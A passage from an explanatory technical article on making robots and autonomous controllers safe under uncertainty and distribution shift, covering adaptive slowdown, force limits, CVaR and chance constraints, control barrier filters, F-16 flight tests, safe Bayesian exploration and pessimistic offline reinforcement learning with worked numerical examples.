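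Lee then added a safety layer, whose first version also capped the speed when the uncertainty reading was high. The cap was active for 18 seconds per mission and made flights run out of time, so Lee switched it off and changed several other rules. The final layer remembers obstacles from the last 15 seconds of depth images and restricts movement towards them. It raised success to 52 per cent and cut crashes to 22 per cent, although 23 per cent of flights then ran out of time. These results are discouraging for the uncertainty reading, because the large gain came from measuring the distance to obstacles, but Lee has not yet tested how well the reading predicts collisions.

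### Slow movements can be unfamiliar too

Slowing down can itself cause a distribution shift. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) slowed a robot arm by splitting each planned movement into smaller ones. The policy then received images at closer intervals along the path than in its training data, and its later plans got worse. Average success on four real tasks, including stacking cubes and pouring almonds, fell from 93.8 per cent at normal speed to 55 per cent at the slowest setting.

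Their remedy adjusts the slowdown to the shape of the planned path. The arm slows almost as much as requested where the path is straight, but stays closer to its normal speed where the path turns, which tends to happen during grasping and placing.

| Requested speed | Simple slowing: actual speed | Simple slowing: success | FreeSpeed: actual speed | FreeSpeed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.68 | 96.2% |
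| 0.3 | 0.37 | 66.2% | 0.47 | 93.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 55.0% | 0.40 | 90.0% |

FreeSpeed slowed the arm less than simple slowing did at each setting, but the smaller slowdown doesn't explain its whole advantage. FreeSpeed succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials at an actual speed of 0.47, while simple slowing succeeded in 82.5 per cent at the higher speed of 0.57.

A rule that ties speed to uncertainty could create a feedback loop. An unfamiliar scene slows the robot, the slower movement makes the next images less familiar, and the robot slows down further. FreeSpeed reduces this problem by staying closest to normal speed when the robot is handling objects, but that may be when a designer most wants it to be gentle. Hu and colleagues measured success and speed, not the force of contact.

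### Sampling more varied actions

*SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) makes a robot choose its movements more randomly when uncertainty is high. The VLAs in the study give a probability to each possible value of a movement, and robots usually carry out the most probable one. SCALE measures whether these probabilities are closer to complete certainty or to an even spread over all values. The more even they are, the higher it sets the "temperature", which controls how often the robot picks a less probable value. If there are only two options and one scores 2 higher than the other, the robot chooses the higher-scoring one 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 88 per cent at a temperature of 1. SCALE also spreads the network's attention more widely over the image when uncertainty rises above its recent average.

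Choi and colleagues tested two policies on a real robot arm, with and without SCALE, using two objects absent from the training data, a soft teddy bear and a small cube. SCALE raised the success rate from 22.9 to 39.6 per cent with one policy and from 43.8 to 56.3 per cent with the other. Each policy had 24 trials per object, so the gains were eight and six extra successes out of 48. Both policies also improved on familiar objects. In one case, the usual method moved an object straight into the side of a bowl, while SCALE moved it along a higher path that cleared the side.

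Varied actions accounted for only part of the improvement. In a set of long simulated tasks, the success rate was 52.7 per cent with neither change, 58.0 with varied actions alone, 56.0 with wider attention alone and 63.3 with both. Wider attention makes the robot look more carefully, which carries little physical risk.

Sampling more varied actions makes sense if a bad attempt does little more harm than a simple failure. An arm that misses a carrot can usually try again. But the temperature changes which movement the robot makes, not how fast or how hard, and Choi and colleagues report only the success rate, which counts a broken glass the same as a harmless miss. If a success counts as 1 and a breakage as −10, then varied actions that raised success from 44 to 56 per cent, but also raised the share of trials with a breakage from 2 to 10 per cent, would lower the average value of a trial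 from 0.24 to −0.44. Choi and colleagues also note that a robot's actions often change its surroundings irreversibly.

Kahn and colleagues assume the opposite, that the main harm comes from fast collisions. The same uncertainty can therefore justify either response, and a designer has to know how much harm each kind of error would do to choose between them.

### Speed and force under shift

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that policies with near-perfect success on a standard set of simulated tasks still differed on its safety measures. One likely reason is that training rewards accurate movements and completed tasks but doesn't limit contact force.

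*PAC-ACT* (2026) measured peak force over 50 randomised trials per policy, against a safety threshold of 60 newtons. ACT, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, had a median peak force of 105.4 newtons. In one out-of-distribution state, it pushed the arm into a rigid table with a recorded force of 8,452.5 newtons. *SafeVLA-Bench* warns that simulators can misjudge brief impacts, so the exact figure means little, but the policy clearly did not ease off in an unfamiliar state. It received only images and joint positions and had no touch sensing. *PAC-ACT* reduced the forces by penalising them in further training, not by measuring uncertainty.

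*ForceHarness* (2026) gives general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, access to a robot's force readings. The researchers changed hidden properties of four tasks without retraining any policy. On wiping, the vision-language-action model π0.5 fell from 14 successes to 3, while methods that used force readings declined little. Across all four tasks, ForceHarness with GPT-6 Astra succeeded 69 times after the changes, only six fewer than before.

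Even with force readings, an imitation policy fell from 151 to 117 successes out of 200. The same kind of policy without them fell from 128 to 107. These counts don't measure how hard the robot pressed. ForceHarness limits force separately, to 8 newtons when the arm is moving freely and 25 newtons when it presses on something deliberately. Neither limit depends on an estimate of uncertainty.

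## Hard limits on risk in control

Some hard limits tighten as uncertainty grows, unlike the fixed force limits in ForceHarness. The collision-avoidance planner of Kahn and colleagues uses a penalty rather than a hard limit, so it weighs the risk of a collision against the manoeuvre's other objectives.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, and hurrying raises its chance of a collision by 1 in 1,000. Hurrying then adds an expected penalty of 1, so the robot hurries whenever the penalty for a late delivery is greater than 1. A rule that forbids any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision would make the robot drive slowly however urgent the delivery is. But with only this rule, risk below the limit doesn't affect the robot's choice, so it will take a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of a collision to save one second. Designers can combine the two, using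 a penalty to discourage risk and a limit that no reward can override.

A badly chosen penalty can also make a robot choose the worse option. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the second is never better. But a robot that minimises the mean plus the variance chooses the second, which scores 3.44 against 3.75 for the first, because its costs vary less.

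### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

A chance constraint requires the probability of breaking a limit to stay below a chosen level:

P(Z > c) ≤ ε

where Z is the loss, c is the limit and ε is the probability that the designers will tolerate. With ε = 0.05, this is the same as requiring the "value at risk", the loss that the agent exceeds in only 5 per cent of cases, to be at most c.

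A chance constraint does not account for how far a loss exceeds the limit. In another example from Majumdar and Pavone, one plan has a possible loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. A second plan has a possible loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At ε = 0.3, the value at risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises value at risk chooses the second.

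Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share ε of cases:

CVaR(Z) = min over γ of ( γ + E[max(Z − γ, 0)] / ε )

The best γ is the value at risk, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst cases exceed it. The worst 30 per cent of cases average 2.67 for the modest plan and about 6.7 billion for the ruinous one. Keeping CVaR below c also satisfies the chance constraint, because the average of the worst cases can't be lower than the mildest of them. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR for measuring market risk. Limiting CVaR requires more caution than the chance constraint does, and Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that controllers based on CVaR can be quite conservative.

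A small risk at each step can add up to a large one. Mestres and colleagues show that if the chance of leaving the safe region is at most δ per step, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. With δ = 1 per cent, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 100 steps is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent requires a δ of about 0.05 per cent. If disturbances have no upper limit, the agent is certain to leave the safe region eventually, so a guarantee of this kind can only cover a finite period.

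### A speed limit that depends on position error

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared is approaching an obstacle that it estimates to be 20 metres away. The estimate has an error with standard deviation σ. Its designers require the stopping distance plus three standard deviations to fit in the 20 metres:

v²/(2 × 5) + 3σ ≤ 20

The highest permitted speed is therefore √(10(20 − 3σ)), which is 13 metres per second when σ is 1 metre and 7.1 when σ is 5 metres. When σ is 7 metres, the error margin alone is 21 metres, so even a speed of zero doesn't qualify. The car cannot show with the required confidence that it hasn't already reached the obstacle, so it needs a fallback.

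If position errors follow a bell curve, a margin of three standard deviations leaves a 0.13 per cent chance of failing to stop in time. If the designers know only the variance, the same margin guarantees only that the chance is at most 10 per cent. Mestres and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which requires a margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations for a failure probability of δ, or 9.9 standard deviations for 1 per cent. With that margin, the car could drive at 10 metres per second when the standard deviation is 1 metre, but could not drive at any speed when it is 5 metres.

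The limit also depends on the car's estimate of σ. If the car estimates σ at 1 metre when it is really 5, it drives at 13 metres per second and needs 17 metres to stop. The remaining 3 metres are 0.6 of a standard deviation, so the chance of failing to stop in time is 27 per cent. The assumed braking strength can be wrong too. On snow, a car that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared would need more than 40 metres to stop.

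*VLM-CASE* (2026) compared driving controllers with and without a corrected friction estimate. Two controllers with fixed limits completed only 6 of 18 runs on snow. They succeeded at the lowest speed on each map but left the lane in a curve at every higher speed. Another controller lowered its friction estimate after a vision-language model identified the snow. It slowed down in the curves and completed all 18 runs, and its average speed was only modestly lower. The result is strong evidence for adjusting the limit, but the model had identified the surface correctly, which would be harder on ice that looks like wet asphalt.

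Stricter limits also make it more common for an agent to have no permitted action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to list the states that an agent might be in, then permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Raising the confidence level made the lists longer, so the agent failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of getting stuck rose only slightly. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead keeps the car moving by turning part of the prohibition back into a penalty. The controller may exceed its CVaR limit by a capped amount, but is penalised for doing so.

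### Robust predictive control

In model predictive control, an agent uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The robust version surrounds the planned path with a margin, often called a tube, that is wide enough for every disturbance the designers allow for.

Suppose a disturbance can push the delivery robot sideways by up to W at each step, and steering reduces any existing deviation to a fraction k of itself. The robot then always stays within

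W / (1 − k)

of its planned path. With W = 10 centimetres and k = 0.5, it stays within 20 centimetres, so the planner can use any path that leaves at least that much room on both sides. Without steering corrections, ten pushes in the same direction would move the robot a whole metre.

The robot then enters a wet corridor with 70 centimetres to spare on each side. The pushes grow to 20 centimetres and steering removes only a fifth of each deviation, so k is 0.8. The tube now extends a metre on each side, so no path fits and the robot has to use its fallback.

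Model uncertainty enters through W and k. Fixed values have to cover the worst floor the robot will ever encounter, which makes the robot too cautious on all the others. A learned model can instead provide a bound that widens where it has little data, but then the guarantee depends on that bound. If the robot still uses the dry-floor values on the wet floor, it leaves 20 centimetres of room but can drift by up to a metre.

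### Filters that change an action only when they have to

A safety filter sits between a policy and the motors. It lets through actions that it can verify are safe and changes the others. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes the core idea as finding a "control invariant set", a set of safe states that the agent can always remain in. A robot 40 centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second is outside this set if it can't stop in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

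A control barrier function, h, measures how much room the agent has left. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. The filter chooses the action u closest to the planned action u₀ that doesn't use up this room too quickly:

minimise (u − u₀)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Let h be the distance to a wall, and suppose the robot can change its speed instantly. Driving towards the wall at speed u reduces h at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the filter leaves a planned speed of 1.5 metres per second unchanged until the wall is 1.5 metres away. It then limits the speed to 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre, and to 0.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres.

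If the robot's true speed can exceed the command by up to d, the filter has to require u ≤ αh − d. With d = 0.3, it allows only 0.7 metres per second at 1 metre. The margin d accounts for model uncertainty, and the guarantee holds only if d is large enough to cover the actual error. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise guarantees that a system respects its limits, provided that disturbances stay within a bound. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation of the filter, which the formal guarantee does not cover.

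For disturbances without a known bound, Mestres and colleagues turn the barrier condition into a chance constraint, and one version of their filter sets the margin with Cantelli's inequality. They tested their approach in simulation and on a four-legged robot. The method assumes that disturbances have the same distribution in every state and at every moment, so its guarantee does not cover a distribution shift.

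The predictive safety filter in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) searches for a plan that keeps the system safe after the proposed action, and overrides the action if it can't verify one. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier function with CVaR. Its filter samples possible positions of the car and an obstacle, based on the known errors of the camera, laser scanner and radio link, and limits the average outcome in the worst cases. It improved the success rate by an average of 12.7 per cent over an ordinary barrier filter, and also ran on a full-scale car. The filter assumes that each sensor's errors follow a bell curve with known spread, so it accounts for noise but not for a sensor that has started to fail in a new way.

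### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. It repeatedly calculates how much room the aircraft would have if it began a backup manoeuvre immediately. The manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

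Here h is the room left before the limit, and β sets how early the filter intervenes. With β = 1, the backup command has a weight of 5 per cent when h is 3, 61 per cent when h is 0.5 and 100 per cent at the limit. The filter moves the action towards a safe manoeuvre rather than towards zero, as uncertain agents sometimes should.

The filter completed all 14 tests over five flights. In some tests, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. It bobbed near the limits because control kept switching between the pilot and the filter.

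The filter enforced the acceleration limit less exactly. It never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The filter modelled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated. A slightly lower limit on the command would have absorbed the error. The tests show that a filter can withstand hostile commands in a real aircraft whose behaviour its designers know well. The tests did not include a damaged aircraft or any other large change in how the aircraft flies.

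### Treating model uncertainty as a failure

A filter can also use the uncertainty signal as a limit. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) start with a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions from camera images. Such a model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action will end safely. In one example, a simulated car drives into a hazard that was missing from the training data, but the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction approves the action.

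Their filter therefore uses the smaller of two margins:

margin = min( distance from known failures, κ × (threshold − u) )

where u is the model uncertainty and κ is a constant. A negative margin counts as a failure, so the robot avoids actions that lead to high uncertainty just as it avoids known accidents. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold just above the uncertainty levels of familiar data. They measure u by taking the total uncertainty of an ensemble and subtracting the noise that its members predict.

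In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and model uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
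| Known failures and ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding model uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures. Using ordinary ensemble variance prevented slightly more failures but made the robot run out of time in more than a quarter of trials. Seo and colleagues argue that this variance also picks up noise. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real tower of blocks, the robot arm failed less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the one for known failures. But a failure rate of one in five is still far from a guarantee. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its camera images.

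*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts to the world model's prediction errors as it runs. After each action, it compares the model's prediction with the state it infers from the new observation. It uses adaptive conformal inference, described earlier, to turn these errors into a range of plausible states, and measures safety by the worst state in that range. The filter can therefore respond to a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence, but only after an error has appeared.

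### Guarding against every nearby distribution

An ordinary chance constraint uses a single estimated distribution of errors. Distributionally robust control requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this version, no outcome may move by more than a radius β.

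In the braking example, this means that every position error could be up to β metres worse than estimated, so the car has to leave β more metres of room:

v²/10 + 3σ + β ≤ 20

With σ = 1 and β = 2, the speed limit falls from 13 to 12.2 metres per second. If the errors shift by 2 metres, the chance of failing to stop in time is still 0.13 per cent. It rises to 2.3 per cent for a shift of 3 metres, 16 per cent for 4 metres and 50 per cent for 5 metres. The guarantee no longer applies beyond the radius, and the calculation can't be used to detect that the shift has passed it.

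The controller of Cherenson and colleagues simulates many possible futures in which the agent follows its ordinary policy for a while and then switches to a backup policy. It counts a future as a failure if the safety margin ever falls below Lβ, where L is the most that one unit of extra disturbance can change the margin. It then chooses the latest switching time for which it can certify a low enough failure rate. They applied the method to models of a simple vehicle, a racing car and an F-16. The proof assumes that the true distribution lies within a known radius β, and they suggest tuning β when the radius is unknown.

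Other methods measure the distance differently. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) bounds how much a shift can raise the probability of a bad outcome. If a robot is allowed to fail in 5 per cent of cases and a shift can add up to 2 percentage points, it has to keep its estimated failure rate below 3 per cent. If the shift can add 5 points or more, no estimate above zero is low enough. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), a method for autonomous driving, adds to CVaR a margin inversely proportional to the tolerated risk, so halving the tolerance doubles the margin.

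All of these methods need the size of the possible shift as an input, which an agent in unfamiliar conditions is unlikely to know. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) gets its set of distributions from the uncertainty estimates of an evidential network, so it depends on those estimates being accurate, and such networks did badly in the *probly* tests. *ℒ₁-DRAC* (2025) points out that a valid set may not exist for some uncertain systems. Its controller uses feedback to limit how far the system's behaviour can drift from the expected distribution, and its designers can calculate the maximum drift in advance if the system meets certain mathematical conditions.

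### Adjusting caution from observed losses

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid estimating the shift at all. Their controller has one setting, λ, that makes the agent bolder as it rises. After each action the controller observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the speed of adjustment. Suppose λ is the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picks up items, ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1. A step without a loss raises the speed by 0.005, and a step with a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.095, so 19 clean steps cancel one total loss.

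The guarantee is that after t steps

average loss ≤ ε + ( (λ₁ − λₛ)/η + K ) / t

The bound holds for the losses that actually occur, even if an adversary chooses the sequence of events and the agent's predictions are arbitrarily bad. The main condition is that a safe setting λₛ exists, meaning that whenever the agent stays at or below λₛ for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most ε. If the belt starts at 0.5, is safe when stopped and needs only one step to become safe, the extra term is 6/t. The average loss is then at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.056 after 1,000.

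A distribution shift can break that condition. Stopping is a safe setting for a conveyor belt, but Lekeufack and colleagues note that pedestrians sometimes ran into a stationary robot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a similar controller and assumes a baseline action that never causes a loss. It also proves that, in the worst case, the extra early loss under this type of controller can't shrink faster than 1/t.

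Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method in simulations and on recorded data. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians from a video recording. Its target was to stay at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. When the method adjusted quickly enough, the robot crossed without a collision in about 17 seconds, roughly 29 per cent faster than a planner that used adaptive conformal inference. A planner that ignored people took 8.6 seconds and collided, and a very cautious one never reached its destination.

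With the slowest adjustment tested, the robot collided with a pedestrian even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target. The average stayed high despite the collision because the robot was far from everyone at many other moments.

The same thing can happen with any loss that the controller averages. In the conveyor example, the bound of 0.056 after 1,000 steps allows a total loss of 56, or 56 events with the maximum loss of 1. One fatal accident would add only 0.001 to the average. Setting ε to zero reduces the permitted total to 6, but a first accident is still possible unless the agent starts at a safe setting. Like adaptive conformal inference, the controller becomes more cautious only after a loss.

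Designers can instead choose the amount of caution before deployment. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) uses a calibration group of damaged robots to choose a safety margin for a new one, so that the expected share of missions with an impassable route is at most 5 per cent. This limit also applies only on average, and the observed share reached 5.8 per cent with one choice of calibration group. The guarantee does not cover robots with damage unlike any in the group. A separate check switches a robot to its fallback if its test movements produce too much uncertainty, but the paper does not guarantee that this check will detect unfamiliar damage.

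## Safe exploration and pessimistic learning

The limits in the previous section keep an agent to actions it already has data on, so it learns little about any others. Suppose the delivery robot never exceeds 0.8 metres per second on wet floors. It might be able to brake safely from 1.2, but it has no wet-floor data from that speed. Its uncertainty about 1.2 stays high, so it keeps to 0.8 and never collects the data that could justify going faster.

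An agent can explore more safely by taking steps small enough that each result helps predict the next. If experiments are too dangerous or expensive, designers can instead train the agent on existing records and make it pessimistic about anything the records don't cover.

### Enlarging a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a setting by trial and error while avoiding bad trials. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), and x is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. The algorithm works as follows:

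1. Start from a few settings that the designers know to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near earlier trials. The lower bound on the score is ℓ(x) = μ(x) − kσ(x), and the upper bound is μ(x) + kσ(x).
3. Certify a new setting x′ as safe if some certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
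4. Among the certified settings, pick out those that could be the best and those that could help to certify more. Try the one with the widest gap between its bounds, then go back to step 2.

The number L in step 3 is the most that the score can change per unit of x. This smoothness assumption, known as Lipschitz continuity, lets the algorithm draw conclusions about settings it has never tried.

Suppose the robot is looking for the fastest safe speed on the wet floor. It brakes with a foam block 60 centimetres ahead, and the score is the distance left when it stops. A speed is safe if at least 10 centimetres remain. The robot can choose speeds in steps of 0.05 metres per second, and its measurements are accurate to within 2 centimetres. The designers set L at 80, assuming that driving 0.1 metres per second faster reduces the remaining distance by at most 8 centimetres. To keep the arithmetic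 short, the lower bound is the measurement minus 2 centimetres, and the robot can certify other speeds as safe only from speeds it has tried.

| Trial | Speed (m/s) | Measured distance left | Lower bound | Fastest certified speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 54 cm | 52 cm | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 34 cm | 32 cm | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 20 cm | 18 cm | 1.35 |

After the first trial, the robot is guaranteed at least 52 − 80 × 0.5 = 12 centimetres at a speed of 1.00, which passes, but only 8 at 1.05, which fails. The safe set grows by less each time because less distance remains. Three trials, all safe, bring the robot within one step of the true limit of 1.40.

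Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. That setting may not be the best overall, because SafeOpt will not cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better region beyond it.

In tests on artificial functions, film ratings, and records of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the safety threshold, while an algorithm without a safety rule soon did. A simpler rule, which always tries the option with the highest upper bound among those certified as safe, was about as safe. But on the artificial functions it sometimes got stuck because it didn't try low-scoring options at the edge of the safe set that would have let the set grow. Escaping the dilemma therefore requires using some trials to gather information,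 even if they bring little immediate reward.

### When the smoothness value is wrong

Suppose the designers had set L at 30. That value is correct on a dry floor for speeds up to about 1.75 metres per second. On the wet floor, the first trial would certify every speed up to 1.90, because 52 − 30 × 1.4 = 10. The robot would stop less than 3 centimetres from the block at a speed of 1.50, and would hit the block at 1.90. SafeOpt would also tend to try the fastest speeds next, because they are furthest from its data and so the most uncertain.

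Even with a correct L, SafeOpt can run unsafe trials if its lower bounds are wrong. These bounds depend on the multiplier k, which the theory calculates from a bound on the function's "norm", a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that existing implementations skip this calculation and use a constant such as 2. The paper ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with a valid L. With k = 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. The theoretical formula led to no such runs with the true norm, but to 1,338 with only a quarter of it, although the designers' tolerance of 1 per cent would allow about 100.

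Choosing a very high norm to be safe can make exploration too cautious. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. It made unsafe trials when the assumed norm was 1. When the assumed norm was 25, it explored too little to find the best setting in the trials available.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive the norm from what they know about a machine. Their alternative, LoSBO, does not use the norm in its safety check. It certifies a setting from a measured result, minus the largest possible measurement error, minus L times the distance, which is the rule in the robot example. The guarantee is certain rather than probable if L and the error bound are right.

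Engineers can sometimes get L from physics. The robot's stopping distance grows with speed at a rate of v/(μg). At 1.5 metres per second, that is 76 centimetres per metre per second if the coefficient of friction is 0.2, and 153 if it is 0.1. Engineers therefore still have to assume the most slippery floor the robot might meet, as they did for the fixed speed limit.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the results so far and takes a norm near the top of their range. In 200 tests it underestimated the true norm twice, within the 10 per cent that the theory allows. They then trained policies for six simulated tasks and changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. The algorithm learned a constant correction to each policy's actions. It improved all six policies without an unsafe trial, while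 SafeOpt with a low norm often broke the limit, sometimes by crashing the lander. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum safely over 30 trials.

This is encouraging evidence for learning after a shift, but each original policy was still safe under the changed conditions, which gave the algorithm a safe starting point. The guarantee also assumes that the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions, which nobody can check in advance.

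### Exploring only where the agent can recover

In SafeOpt, the robot brakes after each trial and somebody puts it back at the start, so the state in which one trial ends does not affect the next. An agent in continuous operation starts each action from the state its last action produced, so, like the safety filters described earlier, it has to keep to states from which it can remain safe.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let an agent explore only where it can recover. They use a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a height, with the goal at the lowest point. If the agent's policy reduces the height at every step from every state below some level, the agent stays below that level and always returns to the goal. Because the agent's model is uncertain, they require the upper bound on the next height to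 be lower than the current height.

An exploratory action may increase the height as long as it leaves the agent below c, where the ordinary policy can bring it back. For example, suppose an agent can rescue a pole from any tilt up to 10 degrees, ignoring how fast the pole is moving. The pole leans at 6 degrees, and the agent predicts that one push will take it to 8 degrees, give or take 1.5. The agent can try this push because the worst case is 9.5 degrees. It can't try another push predicted to take the pole to 8 degrees, give or take 3, because the tilt could reach 11. If similar, safer pushes later narrow that margin to 1.5, the agent can try the second push too.

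The agent chooses the permitted action whose outcome is most uncertain, updates its model, and recalculates its policy and the region from which it can recover. In a simulated test, Berkenkamp and colleagues started with a model in which the pendulum was too light and had no friction. The motor was too weak to keep the pendulum from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. After 50 measurements, the recoverable region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen.

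The method needs an initial policy that is safe near the goal, and the computation grows quickly with the number of variables that describe a state. In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the confidence multiplier at 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious. The same choice caused most of the unsafe runs in the later SafeOpt tests, so one successful experiment is weak evidence that the choice is safe.

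### Learning from a fixed record

Offline learning avoids dangerous trials but leaves wrong predictions uncorrected. Because training favors the actions with the highest predicted reward, it tends to favor actions whose reward the predictions overestimate.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent inside a learned model of the world and subtract a penalty from each reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

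where u is the model's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ is the weight on it. MOReL, a method from the same year, uses a threshold instead. If u is too high, the model sends the agent to an absorbing state, one that it can never leave, with a very low reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's records contain speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. The table gives invented rewards for three speeds, with λ = 1 for MOPO and a threshold of 1 for MOReL.

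| Speed (m/s) | Predicted reward | Uncertainty u | Value in MOPO | Value in MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 13 | 2 | 11 | −100 |
| 3.0 | 18 | 8 | 10 | −100 |

Without pessimism, the robot would choose 3.0. MOReL chooses 1.5, and MOPO chooses 2.0 because the extra reward outweighs the penalty for the extra uncertainty. MOPO's choice depends on λ, and would be 3.0 at λ = 0.5 and 1.5 at λ = 3.

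The two methods also differ in how they treat a sequence of actions. If a shortcut earns 6 more units of reward but includes two unfamiliar steps with a penalty of 2 each, an agent trained with MOPO takes it. MOReL ends the episode at the first unfamiliar step. Yu and colleagues see the softer penalty as a possible advantage, since the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

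Conservative Q-learning needs neither a model of the world nor an uncertainty signal. It learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s, and adds a term to the training loss:

α × ( log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) )

The sum runs over all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. Reducing this term lowers the estimates for actions that look good but are missing from the data, and raises them for the recorded ones. In the example, it would lower the estimates for 2.0 and 3.0 without measuring how unfamiliar either is. With a large enough α, the robot would then choose 1.5. Yu and colleagues object that methods without a world model consider unfamiliar actions only in states in the data, so they do not prepare the agent for unfamiliar states.

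All three methods pull an agent towards familiar actions, which are not always small. If every recorded run was at 1.5 metres per second, 0.5 is as unfamiliar as 2.5. A pessimistic robot will keep driving at 1.5, even if a person would find it obvious that slower is safer.

### What the penalty guarantees

A policy's total reward in the model differs from its total in reality because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next state. MOPO includes a proof that if the penalty λu is at least as large as the resulting error at every step, the penalised total can't be higher than the true one. Training the policy to maximise the penalised total therefore raises a lower bound on its real performance.

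The proof requires u to be an upper bound on the model's error, but nobody can calculate such a bound for a neural network from the data alone. Yu and colleagues instead used the variance their networks predicted. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this variance as an estimate of noise and notes that researchers tried other ensemble-based measures in 2022. An overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the penalty in such methods as ensemble disagreement, which suits the penalty's purpose better. But the penalty almost disappears where the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction.

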